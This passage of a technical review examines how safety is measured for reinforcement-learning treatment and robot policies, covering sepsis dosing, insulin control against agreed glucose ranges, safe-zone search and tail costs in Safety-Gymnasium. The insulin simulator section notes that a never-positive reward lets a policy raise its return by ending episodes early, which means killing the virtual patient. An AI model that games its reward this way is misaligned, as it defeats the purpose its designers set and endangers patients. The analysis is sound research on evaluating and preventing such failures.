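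| Too much fluid | Arterial pressure at least 75, venous pressure at least 15, over 10 litres of accumulated fluid | Highest fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

This is a safe region that depends on the patient's condition, and the ventilator histograms had no such region. A policy can also score better than the clinicians by this standard, which is impossible with a measure of agreement.

Out of 984,269 recorded decision points, clinicians made an unsafe choice in 21,489 and the AI Clinician in 20,079, about 7% fewer. The AI Clinician did better on three of the hazards. On missing fluid, which had by far the fewest cases, the difference was not statistically significant. The significance test treats every decision as independent, although each patient contributes many, so it makes the evidence look stronger than it is.

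The team then retrained the AI Clinician with a penalty of 30 points for each unsafe choice in the records. Its count of unsafe choices fell to 18,929, 12% below the clinicians'. The retrained policy recommended more low-dose vasopressors, which may help some patients with untreated low blood pressure. But under the team's definition, even the smallest vasopressor dose counts as treatment, whether or not the patient's blood pressure recovers. Untreated low blood pressure accounts for nearly three quarters of the clinicians' unsafe choices, so this definition matters for the total.

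Many of those choices may also have been deliberate. Clinicians left low blood pressure untreated in more than half of the cases, and more often when patients were less sick in other respects. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in these patients. They also acknowledge that the data probably still included some patients receiving end-of-life care. Withholding drugs is counted as unsafe in these cases even if the doctor had a good reason.

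Festor and colleagues argue that retraining made the policy safer without much loss of performance, because its estimated value fell only from 99.5 to 90, while the clinicians' value was 0. The clinicians' figure makes these estimates doubtful. If the reward is +100 for survival and −100 for death, as in Satija and colleagues' version of the task, a value of 0 means that half the patients died, but mortality was 21% among Gottesman and colleagues' sepsis patients from the same database.

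### Agreement with clinicians

Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, measured several kinds of agreement with clinicians for two policies trained on MIMIC-III, IQL and Geo-IQL. IQL is implicit Q-learning, the method behind IntelliLung's HybridIQL. Geo-IQL adds a penalty for recorded decisions that are unlike their ten nearest neighbours in the data.

| Measure | IQL | Geo-IQL |
|---|---|---|
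| Same action as the clinician | 68.7% | 64.2% |
| Same action in the last few steps | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| KL divergence | 0.0057 | 0.0052 |
| Vasopressor dose deviation | 0.496 | 0.572 |
| Fluid dose deviation | 0.020 | 0.046 |
| Agreement on extreme actions | 98.4% | 97.9% |

The highest possible simple agreement rate is well below 100%, because clinicians treat similar patients differently. In the states Satija and colleagues used, the clinicians' most common choice made up only 51.4% of decisions on average. Wanjari's rate of 68.7% could therefore be close to the maximum for that data.

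Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of action probabilities in a state. One version is

$$D(\pi_b\,\|\,\pi)=\sum_a \pi_b(a\mid s)\,\log\frac{\pi_b(a\mid s)}{\pi(a\mid s)}$$

The divergence is zero if the policy chooses each action exactly as often as the clinicians do. Suppose a policy copies the clinicians 90% of the time and otherwise gives a dose that no clinician ever gave. Its divergence is −log 0.9, or only about 0.105, however dangerous the new dose is, because actions with $\pi_b=0$ drop out of the sum. Swapping π and $\pi_b$ in the formula makes the divergence infinite, so that version is more useful for a safety check.

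Geo-IQL chooses the same action as clinicians less often than IQL does, but its KL divergence is slightly lower, so which policy is closer to clinical practice depends on the measure. Both divergences are so small that the policies must choose actions in nearly the same proportions as the clinicians.

Wanjari calls IQL a mimic and treats Geo-IQL's lower overall agreement with clinicians as a sign of improvement, but he also treats its higher agreement in the last few steps as a sign of safety. Some of those steps come from patients who died, where matching the clinician is not obviously good. The evidence that Geo-IQL improves on the clinicians comes from its own value estimates, which may be too optimistic.

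### Does agreement only reward imitation?

Measures of agreement favour a policy that copies clinicians over one that improves on them, as coverage does for ventilator settings. Gottesman and colleagues nevertheless recommend staying close to recorded practice, because few patients' records can be used to evaluate a policy that departs from it. On average, only 25 of their 3,855 test patients were treated throughout as their learned policy recommended. They suggest the more modest aim of finding the best decisions clinicians already make and helping doctors "mimic the best doctors at their best moments". *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (2018) similarly blends a learned policy with the clinicians' own, and reports better estimated results from the blend.

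The objection is therefore strong against ranking policies by their agreement with clinicians, but weaker against requiring a minimum number of records. Such a minimum excludes doses with almost no evidence behind them, and a policy that meets it gains nothing by copying clinicians more closely. Satija and colleagues' penalty works this way. Even the policy they rewarded only for avoiding rare treatments chose actions with an average share of 23.4%, far below the 51.4% it would have reached by always choosing the most common treatment. Only new data could show whether a treatment below the minimum works.

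Little such data exists so far. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023) used 24 patient scenarios to study how the AI Clinician's advice affects doctors' prescriptions. In some scenarios its doses differed from those in the records, but the experiment did not treat any patients. *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a 2026 review, describes most of the evidence on AI-guided fluid treatment as retrospective. It accepts the use of such systems to support doctors' decisions, but calls for stronger evidence before they treat patients unsupervised.

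## Blood glucose and the share of time inside a safe range

People with type 1 diabetes produce no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it in doses that change with every meal. Diabetes specialists have agreed on a safe range for blood glucose, so an evaluator can measure how much of an insulin policy's state distribution lies inside a range the profession chose in advance. By contrast, doctors disagree about the right drug doses in sepsis and the best PEEP on a ventilator.

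### The agreed range

A continuous glucose monitor, a small sensor worn on the body, takes a reading every few minutes. In February 2019 a diabetes congress brought together clinicians, researchers and people with diabetes to set targets for these readings. Battelino, Danne and colleagues (2019), in *Clinical Targets for Continuous Glucose Monitoring Data Interpretation*, published the result. The main measure is time in range, the share of readings $g_t$ from 70 to 180 mg/dL:

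$$\mathrm{TIR}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\{70\le g_t\le 180\}$$

| Glucose (mg/dL) | Most adults with diabetes | Older or high-risk adults |
|---|---|---|
| 70–180 | Over 70% of the time | Over 50% |
| Below 70 | Under 4% | Under 1% |
| Below 54 | Under 1% | No separate target |
| Above 180 | Under 25% | No separate target |
| Above 250 | Under 5% | Under 10% |

The rows overlap because time below 54 mg/dL also counts as time below 70. For people under 25, the target for time in range can drop to about 60%, and in pregnancy the range is lower, at 63–140 mg/dL. The more recent Japanese *Consensus statement on novel glucose-related metrics obtained through advanced medical devices* uses the same 70–180 range.

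The evidence behind the targets is decent but indirect. In data from a large older trial, each 10% reduction in time in range was associated with a 64% higher rate of worsening eye disease and a 40% higher rate of an early sign of kidney damage. Battelino and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had yet run long-term trials of the measure. The targets for type 1 diabetes also partly reflect what automated insulin pumps could achieve at the time.

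### Why a low reading is worse than a high one

Too much insulin makes glucose fall, sometimes quickly, and a severe low can cause a coma or death. High glucose, which results from too little insulin, does most of its damage over years. The targets allow up to six hours a day above 180 mg/dL but less than one hour below 70, and Battelino and colleagues advise reducing the lows first.

Time in range ignores this difference, so designers of insulin policies usually base the reward on something else. A common choice is the Magni risk function, which gives each reading a penalty. Emerson, Guy and McConville (2022), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Safer Blood Glucose Control*, write it as

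$$\mathrm{risk}(g)=10\,\Big(3.5506\,\big((\ln g)^{0.8353}-3.7932\big)\Big)^2$$

and use its negative as the reward. The function gives these values:

| Glucose (mg/dL) | 40 | 50 | 70 | 100 | 139 | 180 | 250 | 280 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 84 | 56 | 25 | 6 | 0 | 3 | 18 | 25 | 56 |

A reading of 70 is as bad as one of 280, and 50 is as bad as 400. (Anyone reusing the formula should take it from Emerson and colleagues. Fox, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Closed-Loop Blood Glucose Control*, print it with a misplaced bracket and a different constant, which puts the risk at 70 above 500 instead of the 25 they intend.)

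The reward can penalise a reading inside the agreed range more than one outside it. A glucose of 75 is in range but has a risk of 20, while 190 is out of range but has a risk of 5. A policy trained on this reward will therefore let glucose stay slightly above 180 for longer if that reduces the time near 70.

### Two days with the same time in range

Suppose two people each spend 90% of a day at 139 mg/dL, where the risk is zero. For the other 2 hours and 24 minutes, the first is at 200 mg/dL after dinner, and the second is at 50 mg/dL while asleep.

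| | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| Time in range | 90% | 90% |
| Time below 70 | 0% | 10% |
| Time below 54 | 0% | 10% |
| Average risk over the day | 0.7 | 5.6 |

Both people easily meet the 70% target for time in range. The first also meets all the other targets. The second spends ten times as long below 54 mg/dL as the target allows, and could be in serious danger before morning. Time in range is therefore of little use for judging safety unless time below range is reported with it.

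### Controllers trained in a simulator, 2020

Researchers can test insulin policies far more freely than sepsis policies because they have a credible simulator, UVA/Padova, which models how glucose and insulin move through the body. US regulators accept it as a substitute for animal trials. The version that Fox and colleagues used has 30 virtual patients, split equally among children, adolescents and adults.

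Each patient has a separately trained policy. Every five minutes, the policy takes the last four hours of glucose and insulin data as input and chooses a dose. Meal times aren't part of the input, so the policy has to infer meals from the rise in glucose.

The Magni reward is never positive, so a policy can improve its return by ending the episode early, which happens when the patient's glucose goes below 10 or above 1,000 mg/dL. Under this reward alone, killing the patient can therefore improve the return. To discourage this, Fox and colleagues subtracted 100,000 from the reward for such an ending. On six patients, this cut the rate of catastrophic failure, which they define as glucose below 5 mg/dL, from 4.2% of runs to 0.2%.

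The main comparison was with PID control, the standard method in commercial pumps. A PID controller bases the dose on how far glucose is from its target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. Each method ran for 9,000 simulated ten-day periods. "RL-Scratch" is the policy trained from scratch on one patient, and "RL-Trans" starts from another patient's policy and adapts it. The last two methods also receive meal announcements. All figures except failure rates are medians over runs.

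| Method | Risk | In range | Below 70 | Above 180 | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 8.86 | 71.7% | 2.0% | 24.7% | 0.12% |
| RL-Scratch | 6.50 | 72.7% | 0.7% | 26.2% | 0.07% |
| RL-Trans | 6.83 | 71.9% | 1.0% | 26.6% | 0.22% |
| PID with meals | 8.31 | 76.5% | 3.2% | 18.7% | 0.00% |
| RL with meals | 4.24 | 77.1% | 0.0% | 22.4% | 0.00% |

The ranking of two pairs depends on the measure. PID with meals spends almost four percentage points more time in range than RL-Scratch and has no failures. RL-Scratch has the lower risk, because it spends less than a quarter as much time below 70. The comparison isn't quite fair to RL-Scratch, which, unlike PID with meals, gets no help from the patient.

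RL-Trans has a better median risk than PID, about the same time in range and half as much time below 70, but it failed in 20 runs while PID failed in 11. If the runs were independent, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in seven, so it is uncertain which controller fails more often. Still, it is hard to recommend RL-Trans as the safer controller based on its median risk.

PID with meals has a median of 3.2% of time below 70, which meets the 4% target, but in a quarter of its runs the figure was 8.8% or more. The quartiles contradict the abstract's claim that total time below range fell from 4,610 days to 6. In a quarter of the runs for RL with meals, the virtual patient spent at least 0.9% of the ten days below 70, which adds up to about 200 days in those runs alone.

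### How rare failures escape notice

Training produced a new version of each policy after every round, and the versions varied widely. When Fox and colleagues tested the final version, almost half of the runs ended in catastrophic failure. Choosing the version with the lowest average risk on separate validation data still left nearly a fifth of runs failing. They then discarded every version under which glucose had fallen below 30 mg/dL during validation and chose the one with the lowest average risk from the rest, which cut the failure rate to 0.07%. The training was the same throughout, so this last drop came from checking for dangerously low glucose as well as average risk.

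A test with too few runs can also miss rare failures. RL-Trans failed in 20 of 9,000 runs, but in none of the first 450, which together cover more than 12 years of simulated life. At a failure rate of 0.22%, a set of 450 runs would contain one failure on average, but about 37% of such sets would contain none. An evaluator would need about 1,350 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

Fox and colleagues also found only 5 failures when they cut the runs to three days, and they conclude that longer runs fail more often. But the failure rate per day is almost the same for both lengths (about 0.02%), so longer runs fail more often mostly because there is more time for a failure to happen. A rate of 0.22% per ten days comes to about 8% a year if every patient faces the same risk. Real patients would do better because they can eat something sugary when they feel their blood glucose is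 low, which the virtual patients never do.

### Learning from recorded doses, 2022

RL-Scratch needed 16.5 years of data per patient, which rules out learning on a real person. Emerson and colleagues instead trained policies from fixed records, using about 208 days of simulated data per patient, generated by a PID controller with some random variation. CQL and BCQ, which also appeared in the ventilator studies, favour doses similar to those in the records. So does TD3-BC, which adds a penalty for departing from the recorded dose. SAC-RNN, a version of Fox and colleagues' method, learned by trial and error in the simulator. The returns below are totals over ten days.

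| Method | Return | In range | Below 70 | Coefficient of variation | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3-BC | −37,955 | 65.3% | 0.2% | 33.3% | 0% |
| BCQ | −41,034 | 65.8% | 1.0% | 35.1% | 0% |
| CQL | −45,259 | 56.2% | 0.1% | 30.3% | 0% |
| PID | −49,077 | 61.6% | 0.4% | 33.5% | 0% |
| SAC-RNN | −93,480 | 34.9% | 4.1% | 29.6% | 13.3% |

The overall return reported for PID is probably a misprint. It puts PID behind CQL, although PID is ahead by more than five points on time in range. Emerson and colleagues also give results for each age group, and PID has the better return in all three. The groups are the same size, so PID can't be behind overall. Its three group returns average −39,221, which suggests that the overall figure should be −39,077 and that one digit is wrong. With that correction, PID beats CQL on both measures, and TD3-BC's lead over PID becomes small in return but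 is unchanged in time in range.

The adolescent results are a sounder example. BCQ and TD3-BC had almost the same return (−39,932 and −39,363, a gap within the margin of error), but BCQ kept glucose in range for 64.9% of the time and TD3-BC for 62.0%. Glucose was below 70 for 1.6% of the time under BCQ and 0.1% under TD3-BC. BCQ therefore produced about 42 more minutes a day in range and about 22 more minutes a day of low glucose, a difference barely reflected in the return. Both policies meet the targets for this age group, and a doctor might reasonably choose either, depending on how well the patient notices lows.

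The coefficient of variation, a measure of spread, can mislead. It is the standard deviation of glucose divided by the mean, and the consensus target is 36% or less. SAC-RNN has the best value in the table even though more than one in eight of its runs ended in failure. Its patients had high glucose 61% of the time, which raised the mean and so lowered the ratio. Emerson and colleagues tested the final version of each SAC-RNN policy, and Fox and colleagues found that using the final version is the riskiest way to choose a policy.

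The zeros in the last column also call for caution. Thirty patients, three training runs and three tests of each make 270 ten-day runs per method. Zero failures in 270 runs is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 1.1%, which is five times the rate of RL-Trans.

TD3-BC's performance also depends on who or what produced its training data. With data from the 20th-best PID settings instead of the best, its time below range rose by about 8 percentage points, to roughly twice the consensus limit. This was still 4.7 points better than the controller it learned from, so TD3-BC would pass if judged against that controller but fail if judged against the fixed targets.

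### New patients and safety filters, 2025–2026

Fox et al. and Emerson et al. tested each policy on the patient it was trained for, whereas Kwon, Lamp and Feng (2026) tested policies on unseen patients in *Safety Generalization Under Distribution Shift in Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They trained policies with eight algorithms designed to keep expected cost within a limit, across three combinations of diabetes type and treatment and three age groups, for a total of 72 settings. Policies that met the limit in training often broke safety requirements on unseen patients, whose bodies absorb and respond to insulin differently. The limit applied to the average cost over episodes with the training patients, so meeting it did not guarantee safety for other patients.

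Their remedy is a "shield", a filter between the policy and the patient:

1. If glucose is below 60 mg/dL, the shield recommends sugar, for example 15 g of carbohydrate, and blocks all insulin.
2. If glucose is 80 or above, a second model, fitted to the patient's recent data, predicts the effect of the policy's most likely doses. The shield penalises doses that would lead to a low or a high.
3. Between 60 and 80 the shield does nothing.

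The gap in the middle is deliberate, because small errors in the readings made the filter overreact there and repeatedly recommend eating. As a result, between 60 and 70, where the patient is already below range, safety depends entirely on the original policy. The penalties in step 2 are also finite, so a dangerous dose becomes less likely but not impossible. Even so, Kwon and colleagues report gains of 13–14% in time in range for two strong algorithms, along with lower risk.

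*Integrating Neural Differential Forecasting with Safe Reinforcement Learning for Blood Glucose Regulation* (2025) uses a similar filter. It predicts glucose 30 minutes ahead, estimates how uncertain the prediction is, and reduces or rejects insulin doses that could cause a low. In the UVA/Padova simulator it raised time in range and cut the risk of lows by more than 60% compared with other controllers.

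*GUIDE* (Khamesian, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest time in range in this recent work, 85.49%, with little time below range, for a learner that combines CQL with imitation. The policy recommends food as well as insulin, so it can correct low blood glucose directly, which an insulin pump can't do. The figure is therefore not comparable with the 65% that TD3-BC reached.

### What shares of time leave out

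Suppose two people each spend 4% of a fortnight, or 13 hours and 26 minutes, at 65 mg/dL and the rest at 139 mg/dL. One has two lows a day of about 29 minutes each. The other has two overnight lows in the whole fortnight, each lasting almost seven hours. Both people have the same time in range, time below range, average risk and coefficient of variation, because none of these measures depends on the order of the readings. Counting episodes gives 28 for the first person and 2 for the second, which makes the second look safer. Comparing the longest episodes makes the first look safer.

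Time-in-range measures only partly account for how low glucose falls. The separate limit at 54 mg/dL distinguishes a mild low from a serious one, but readings of 53 and 35 count the same, even though Emerson and colleagues describe anything below 40 as life-threatening. The Magni risk accounts for depth better.

In 2017, a panel recommended 14 glucose measures for clinicians, including episodes lasting at least 15 minutes, the area under the glucose curve, two risk indices and separate figures for day and night. A 2019 panel cut the list to ten for everyday practice and dropped these four. A shorter list suits a short appointment, but a researcher with a simulator has time for more detail. For each ten-day run, an evaluator could record the lowest reading and the longest spell below 70 mg/dL, then average each over the worst tenth of runs, as CVaR does.

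Readings from real patients can also be wrong or missing. Lying on the sensor can produce a false low lasting up to half an hour, which is half the time allowed below 70 each day. The consensus accepts two weeks of data even if the sensor worked only 70% of the time, so more than four days may be missing. Battelino and colleagues suggest collecting up to four weeks of data for people whose glucose varies a lot.

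### Finding the region from the policy

All these measures show how much time a policy spends outside a fixed region. In *Finding Safe Zones of Markov Decision Processes Policies*, Cohen, Mansour and Moshkovitz (2022) instead fix how often an episode may leave the region and look for the smallest region that meets this condition.

Let F be a set of states and τ the sequence of states, or trajectory, in one episode. The trajectory escapes F if even one of its states is outside. The escape probability is

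$$\Delta(F)=P(\tau\not\subseteq F)$$

and F is "ρ-safe" if Δ(F) is at most ρ. The aim is to find a ρ-safe set with as few states as possible. Its size is k*(ρ).

The escape probability is a much stricter measure than the share of time in range. Someone whose glucose goes above 180 for an hour after dinner every day has a time in range of 96%, but an escape probability of 1, because every day includes an escape. The word "safe" is also misleading. A safe zone contains what a policy usually does, whether or not that is desirable. If a controller lets glucose fall to 40 every night, its safe zone includes 40. An evaluator would still have to compare the zone with the agreed range.

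The obvious method, taking the states that the policy visits most often, can fail badly because leaving out one state that every trajectory needs makes all of them escape the chosen set. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a reduced office program that keeps the most popular functions but omits saving.

Finding the best set is NP-hard, so no efficient exact method exists unless a famous conjecture in computer science is false. This holds even when the transition probabilities are known and episodes last only two steps. The proof uses a network in which every point has d neighbours. A walker starts at one point and twice moves to a random neighbour. If k points are all connected to one another and the walker starts among them, each step stays inside the group with probability (k − 1)/d, so the walker stays inside throughout with probability

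$$\Big(\frac{k-1}{d}\Big)^2$$

Any k points that are not all connected to each other do worse. Finding the best safe zone from each starting point would therefore solve the well-known hard problem of deciding whether the network contains a fully connected group of size k. The search is easy for glucose alone, because glucose changes gradually and the zone is an interval, but it becomes hard when the state has many variables.

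Cohen and colleagues therefore settle for an approximation:

1. Start with a set that contains only the initial state.
2. Run the policy for one episode and count the states in its trajectory that are not yet in the set. Call this number n.
3. If n is above zero, add the whole trajectory with probability 1/n. Otherwise discard it.
4. After each addition, estimate the escape probability from new episodes. Stop once the estimate is at most 2ρ + ε, where ε is the allowed error.

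Step 3 keeps the set small. A trajectory with 50 new states has only a 1 in 50 chance of being added, so it contributes one state on average, the same as a trajectory with a single new state. While the algorithm is running, more than a fraction 2ρ of trajectories leave the current set. At most a fraction ρ leave the best possible set, so at least half of the trajectories that leave the current set lie entirely inside the best one. The algorithm therefore adds, on average, at least as many states from the best set as from outside it, and the expected size of the final set is at most 2k*.

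Repeating the procedure and keeping the smallest result gives, with probability 0.99, a set whose escape probability is at most 2ρ + 2ε and whose size is at most (2 + δ)k*. A smaller δ requires more repetitions. For example, if 100 states are enough to contain 95% of trajectories, the algorithm finds a set of slightly more than 200 states that contains almost 90%.

Cohen and colleagues tried this on a 30 × 30 grid. The agent starts in the middle of the left edge and has to reach the middle of the right edge. One move in ten takes it down instead of in the direction it chose. One policy goes right until it reaches the far edge and then climbs back up. The other returns to the middle row after every slip before continuing right.

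The first policy reaches the goal in fewer steps, but its trajectories spread out over the grid. It took 250 of the 900 squares to contain just over 80% of them, while about 126 squares (14%) contained more than 85% of the second policy's trajectories.

The difference in speed must be tiny. Either policy needs about 32 attempts to move 29 squares to the right, and about three of these end in a slip. Undoing a slip takes 1.25 moves on average, whether the agent does it at once or at the end, so both policies need about 36 moves. The first policy gains an advantage only if it slips all the way to the bottom row, about 15 squares down, where it can't fall any further. With a reward of −1 per move, the two policies would have almost the same expected return, but an engineer inspecting every square the agent normally uses would have about half as many to check under the second.

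## Safety-Gymnasium: average cost and the worst tenth of episodes

Safety-Gymnasium is a standard set of test tasks for simulated robots. A policy usually counts as safe if its average cost per episode is within a budget, so it can pass despite a few dangerous episodes. In October 2026, Tetteh and Fleming also measured the cost of the worst tenth of episodes. On the standard navigation tasks, every policy they tested exceeded the budget by this measure, including the few that met it on average. On running tasks, several methods kept the cost of the worst tenth within budget.

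### Reward, cost and a budget of 25

*Safety-Gymnasium* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) is a benchmark built at Peking University as a successor to OpenAI's Safety Gym. In its navigation tasks, a robot drives to a series of goals, presses buttons or pushes a box while avoiding obstacles. Each name combines the robot, the task and the level, so PointGoal1 is the goal task for a simple robot called Point, at the first level with obstacles. In the velocity tasks, simulated animals and people earn reward for running but must stay below a speed limit.

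Each step produces a reward and a separate cost. On PointGoal1, the cost is 1 for every step the robot spends inside a "hazard", a marked danger area. The arena also contains a vase, but it does not count towards the cost, according to Safety-Gymnasium's online documentation. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps and the usual cost budget is 25, so on average the robot may spend 2.5% of a full episode in hazards.

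With J_R for expected return, J_C for expected episodic cost and d for the budget, the usual aim is

$$\max_\pi J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

Many algorithms handle the constraint with a multiplier λ. They maximise $J_R-\lambda(J_C-d)$, raise λ when the mean cost is above the budget and lower it when the mean is below. So λ depends only on the mean cost, not on how the cost is spread across episodes. The benchmark's published results also contain only average costs.

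### Five algorithms, 100 episodes each

Tetteh and Fleming's test works as follows:

1. Train a policy for one million steps and keep the final version.
2. Run it for 100 new episodes, each with a new layout, without the random variation in its actions that it used for exploration.
3. Add up the cost of each episode and sort the totals, so that $C_{(1)}$ is the lowest and $C_{(100)}$ the highest.
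4. Average the ten highest:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_{0.1}(C)=\frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=91}^{100}C_{(i)}$$

They repeat this for each training run and average the results. A policy is tail-safe if this average, called the tail cost below, is at most 25.

They first tested five standard algorithms. Three add the multiplier λ to a general-purpose learner (SAC, TRPO or PPO). The other two, CPO and FOCOPS, build the constraint into each policy update.

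| Task | Algorithm | Runs | Return | Mean cost | Tail cost | Tail cost ÷ budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| PointGoal1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| PointGoal1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| PointGoal1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 4 | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 3 | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| PointGoal2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 3 | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
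| PointGoal2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 1 | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| PointButton1 | FOCOPS | 3 | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| PointButton1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 2 | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

Only CPO kept its mean cost within the budget, and its worst tenth of episodes still had an average cost of 139. The other eight entries exceeded the budget on mean cost, so that measure alone is enough to identify them as failures. The highest figure, 18.2 times the budget, comes from a single training run.

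These policies may not be the best the algorithms can produce. On PointGoal1, Ji and colleagues report a mean cost of about 23 for TRPO-Lagrangian, roughly half the 47 in the table. In their own comparison of three software versions of CPO, the mean cost on this task ranged from 1.1 to 2.05 times the budget. The results in the table therefore depend on the particular training runs and settings as well as on the algorithms.

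### At most ten times the mean

The mean does put a limit on the tail. Let m be the mean cost over all episodes, T the mean over the worst tenth and R the mean over the other nine tenths. Then

$$m=0.1\,T+0.9\,R$$

Costs are never negative, so R is at least zero and T is at most 10m. Dividing T/m by ten gives the share of the total cost that falls in the worst tenth of episodes. For CPO on PointGoal1, T/m is 139/19 = 7.3, so about 73% of the total cost came from the worst tenth of episodes. The other episodes had an average cost of less than 6.

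In PointPush1, the robot pushes a box. OQ-SAC, the method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted for their own experiments, had a mean cost of 20 and a tail cost of 204 on this task. They give the ratio as 10.2, but it cannot exceed 10. The mean was presumably rounded down from 20.4 or a little more, which would put the true ratio at or just under 10. Almost all the cost fell in the worst tenth of episodes, and the other 90% had hardly any violations.

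The limit can also show that a policy's worst episodes were within budget on average. If the mean cost over a set of test episodes is 2.5 or less, the worst tenth of those episodes can't average more than 25. Ji and colleagues report mean costs that round to zero for some policies, such as PPO-Lagrangian on HalfCheetah, a task with a two-legged runner. The worst tenth of episodes in that test must therefore have averaged within budget, although nobody reported that average.

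### A higher return with a much worse tail

Tetteh and Fleming then compared OQ-SAC with two of the standard algorithms on four running tasks. OQ-SAC predicts 16 quantiles of the future cost of each action and penalises the average of the four highest. While collecting data, it also shifts its actions towards those that might turn out better than expected.

| Task | OQ-SAC return | OQ-SAC tail cost | SAC-Lagrangian return | SAC-Lagrangian tail cost |
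|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2868 | 0 | 3255 | 597 |
| Hopper | 877 | 1.0 | 1164 | 97 |
| Ant | 2656 | 0.9 | 2909 | 6.1 |
| Walker2d | 1617 | 10.7 | 1273 | 6.8 |

A ranking by return would put SAC-Lagrangian first on HalfCheetah, even though it spent an average of 597 steps above the speed limit in its worst tenth of episodes. However, its mean cost was 308, so checking the average against the ordinary budget would also have ruled it out. Its return varied widely, with a standard deviation of 2757 across three training runs, compared with 46 for OQ-SAC.

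The tail-aware penalty doesn't seem to be what made OQ-SAC safe. On HalfCheetah and Hopper, a version that penalised the mean of the predicted quantiles was also tail-safe in all three runs, and on Hopper it had a higher return (1246 against 877). Lowering the mean budget during training can also make a policy tail-safe. In one HalfCheetah run with a training budget of 10 instead of 25, SAC-Lagrangian had a tail cost of zero, although its return was only 1693.

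The baselines again look weak. PPO-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 548 on HalfCheetah in these tests, but almost none in Ji and colleagues' tests. The comparison is therefore better evidence that safe, fast running is possible than that OQ-SAC is the best way to achieve it.

### Training against the tail: WCSAC

*Safety-constrained reinforcement learning with a distributional safety critic* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2022) describes Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic (WCSAC), an earlier algorithm that uses the tail of the cost distribution in training. Its safety critic is a network that estimates the whole distribution of future cost after an action, not only the average. WCSAC trains the policy to maximise expected reward minus a weighted CVaR of that cost, and raises the weight whenever the estimated CVaR is above the budget.

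The simpler version of WCSAC assumes that costs follow a normal distribution with mean Q and variance V. The CVaR is then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha=Q+\frac{\phi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt V$$

where φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. At α = 0.1 this is the mean plus 1.75 standard deviations. The assumption can hide exactly the failures the method is meant to prevent. Suppose 90% of episodes cost nothing and 10% cost 35. The mean is 3.5 and the standard deviation 10.5, so the formula gives 21.9, which is within a budget of 25. The true figure is 35.

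A second version learns the quantiles of the cost directly and needs no such assumption. On PointGoal, Yang and colleagues trained it to keep the worst half of episodes within the cost limit of 25, and those episodes averaged 22.6. PPO-Lagrangian met the limit across all episodes, with an average of 24.5, but its worst half averaged 30.1. The second version's return was 9.2, compared with 15.5 when the same method was trained to limit the mean cost.

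Limits on the worst tenth can be worked out from these figures. The safer policy's mean cost was 20.8, so the better half of its episodes averaged 19.0. The next 40% must have cost at least as much, which leaves at most

$$\frac{0.5\times 22.6-0.4\times 19.0}{0.1}=37$$

for the worst tenth. This could still be over budget, but it is far below the 110 or more that Tetteh and Fleming found for standard algorithms on PointGoal1. Yang and colleagues trained for 4.5 million steps, more than four times as long, on the older Safety Gym. Longer training may therefore help to control the tail in navigation. However, their spread is surprisingly narrow for random layouts. Even for SAC with no safety constraint, the better half of episodes averaged 54 and the worse half 72. If each of their data points was itself an average of several episodes, the real tails were longer.

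### Tighter constraints in navigation

Tetteh and Fleming tried four families of stricter constraints, in 29 training runs on PointGoal1 and nine on PointButton1:

- **Feasibility gating.** A network predicts the worst violation ahead. The policy pursues reward where the network predicts safety and tries to reduce the violation everywhere else.
- **Budget as state.** The policy's input includes the share of the budget it has left. This starts at 1 and falls by 1/25 for each unit of cost. Once it drops below zero, a penalty replaces the reward.
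- **Tail-driven multiplier.** λ responds to the tail of the last ten training episodes instead of the mean. One version uses the CVaR at α = 0.1, which for ten episodes is just the single costliest one, so the signal is very noisy.
- **Tail estimates for each action.** A network predicts 32 quantiles of future cost, much as in WCSAC's second version, and the policy avoids actions with a high upper tail.

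All four failed in the same way. As the penalty on cost grew, return fell towards zero, but tail cost on PointGoal1 stayed above about 130 and often rose. On PointButton1, the two families tested had tail costs of 200 to 420 with almost no return. Only 17 settings on PointGoal1, one of them unconstrained, went through the full 100-episode test. The evidence from the other runs comes from training logs.

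Tetteh and Fleming suggest that hazards may lie where the robot has to go, so a penalty for entering them also discourages the task. This would explain the lost return, but we might expect a robot that has stopped attempting the task to have low costs too.

One possible reason is that a robot can get stuck in a hazard. A cost of 139 on PointGoal1 means 139 steps inside hazards. In the costliest navigation episodes that Tetteh and Fleming plotted, violations built up over long stretches. Yang and colleagues saw a robot get trapped in a hazard early in training, before it reached the goal. A policy that has learned to move very little could stay in a hazard for hundreds of steps if it drifts into one. Videos or position plots of the ten worst episodes would show whether this happened.

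Tightening an ordinary mean budget also affects tasks differently. *Seeing Before Colliding* (2026) reports a test of a version of PPO-Lagrangian on FormulaOne, a driving task, with budgets of 15, 25 and 35 and one training run per budget. The policy had a return of about 63.8 at all three budgets, and its mean cost exceeded the budget each time, at between 41 and 47. In *HASARD* (2025), a benchmark in which agents see their surroundings through images, PPO-Lagrangian's cost stayed close to the budget, and lower budgets reduced its reward.

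### Why running was easier

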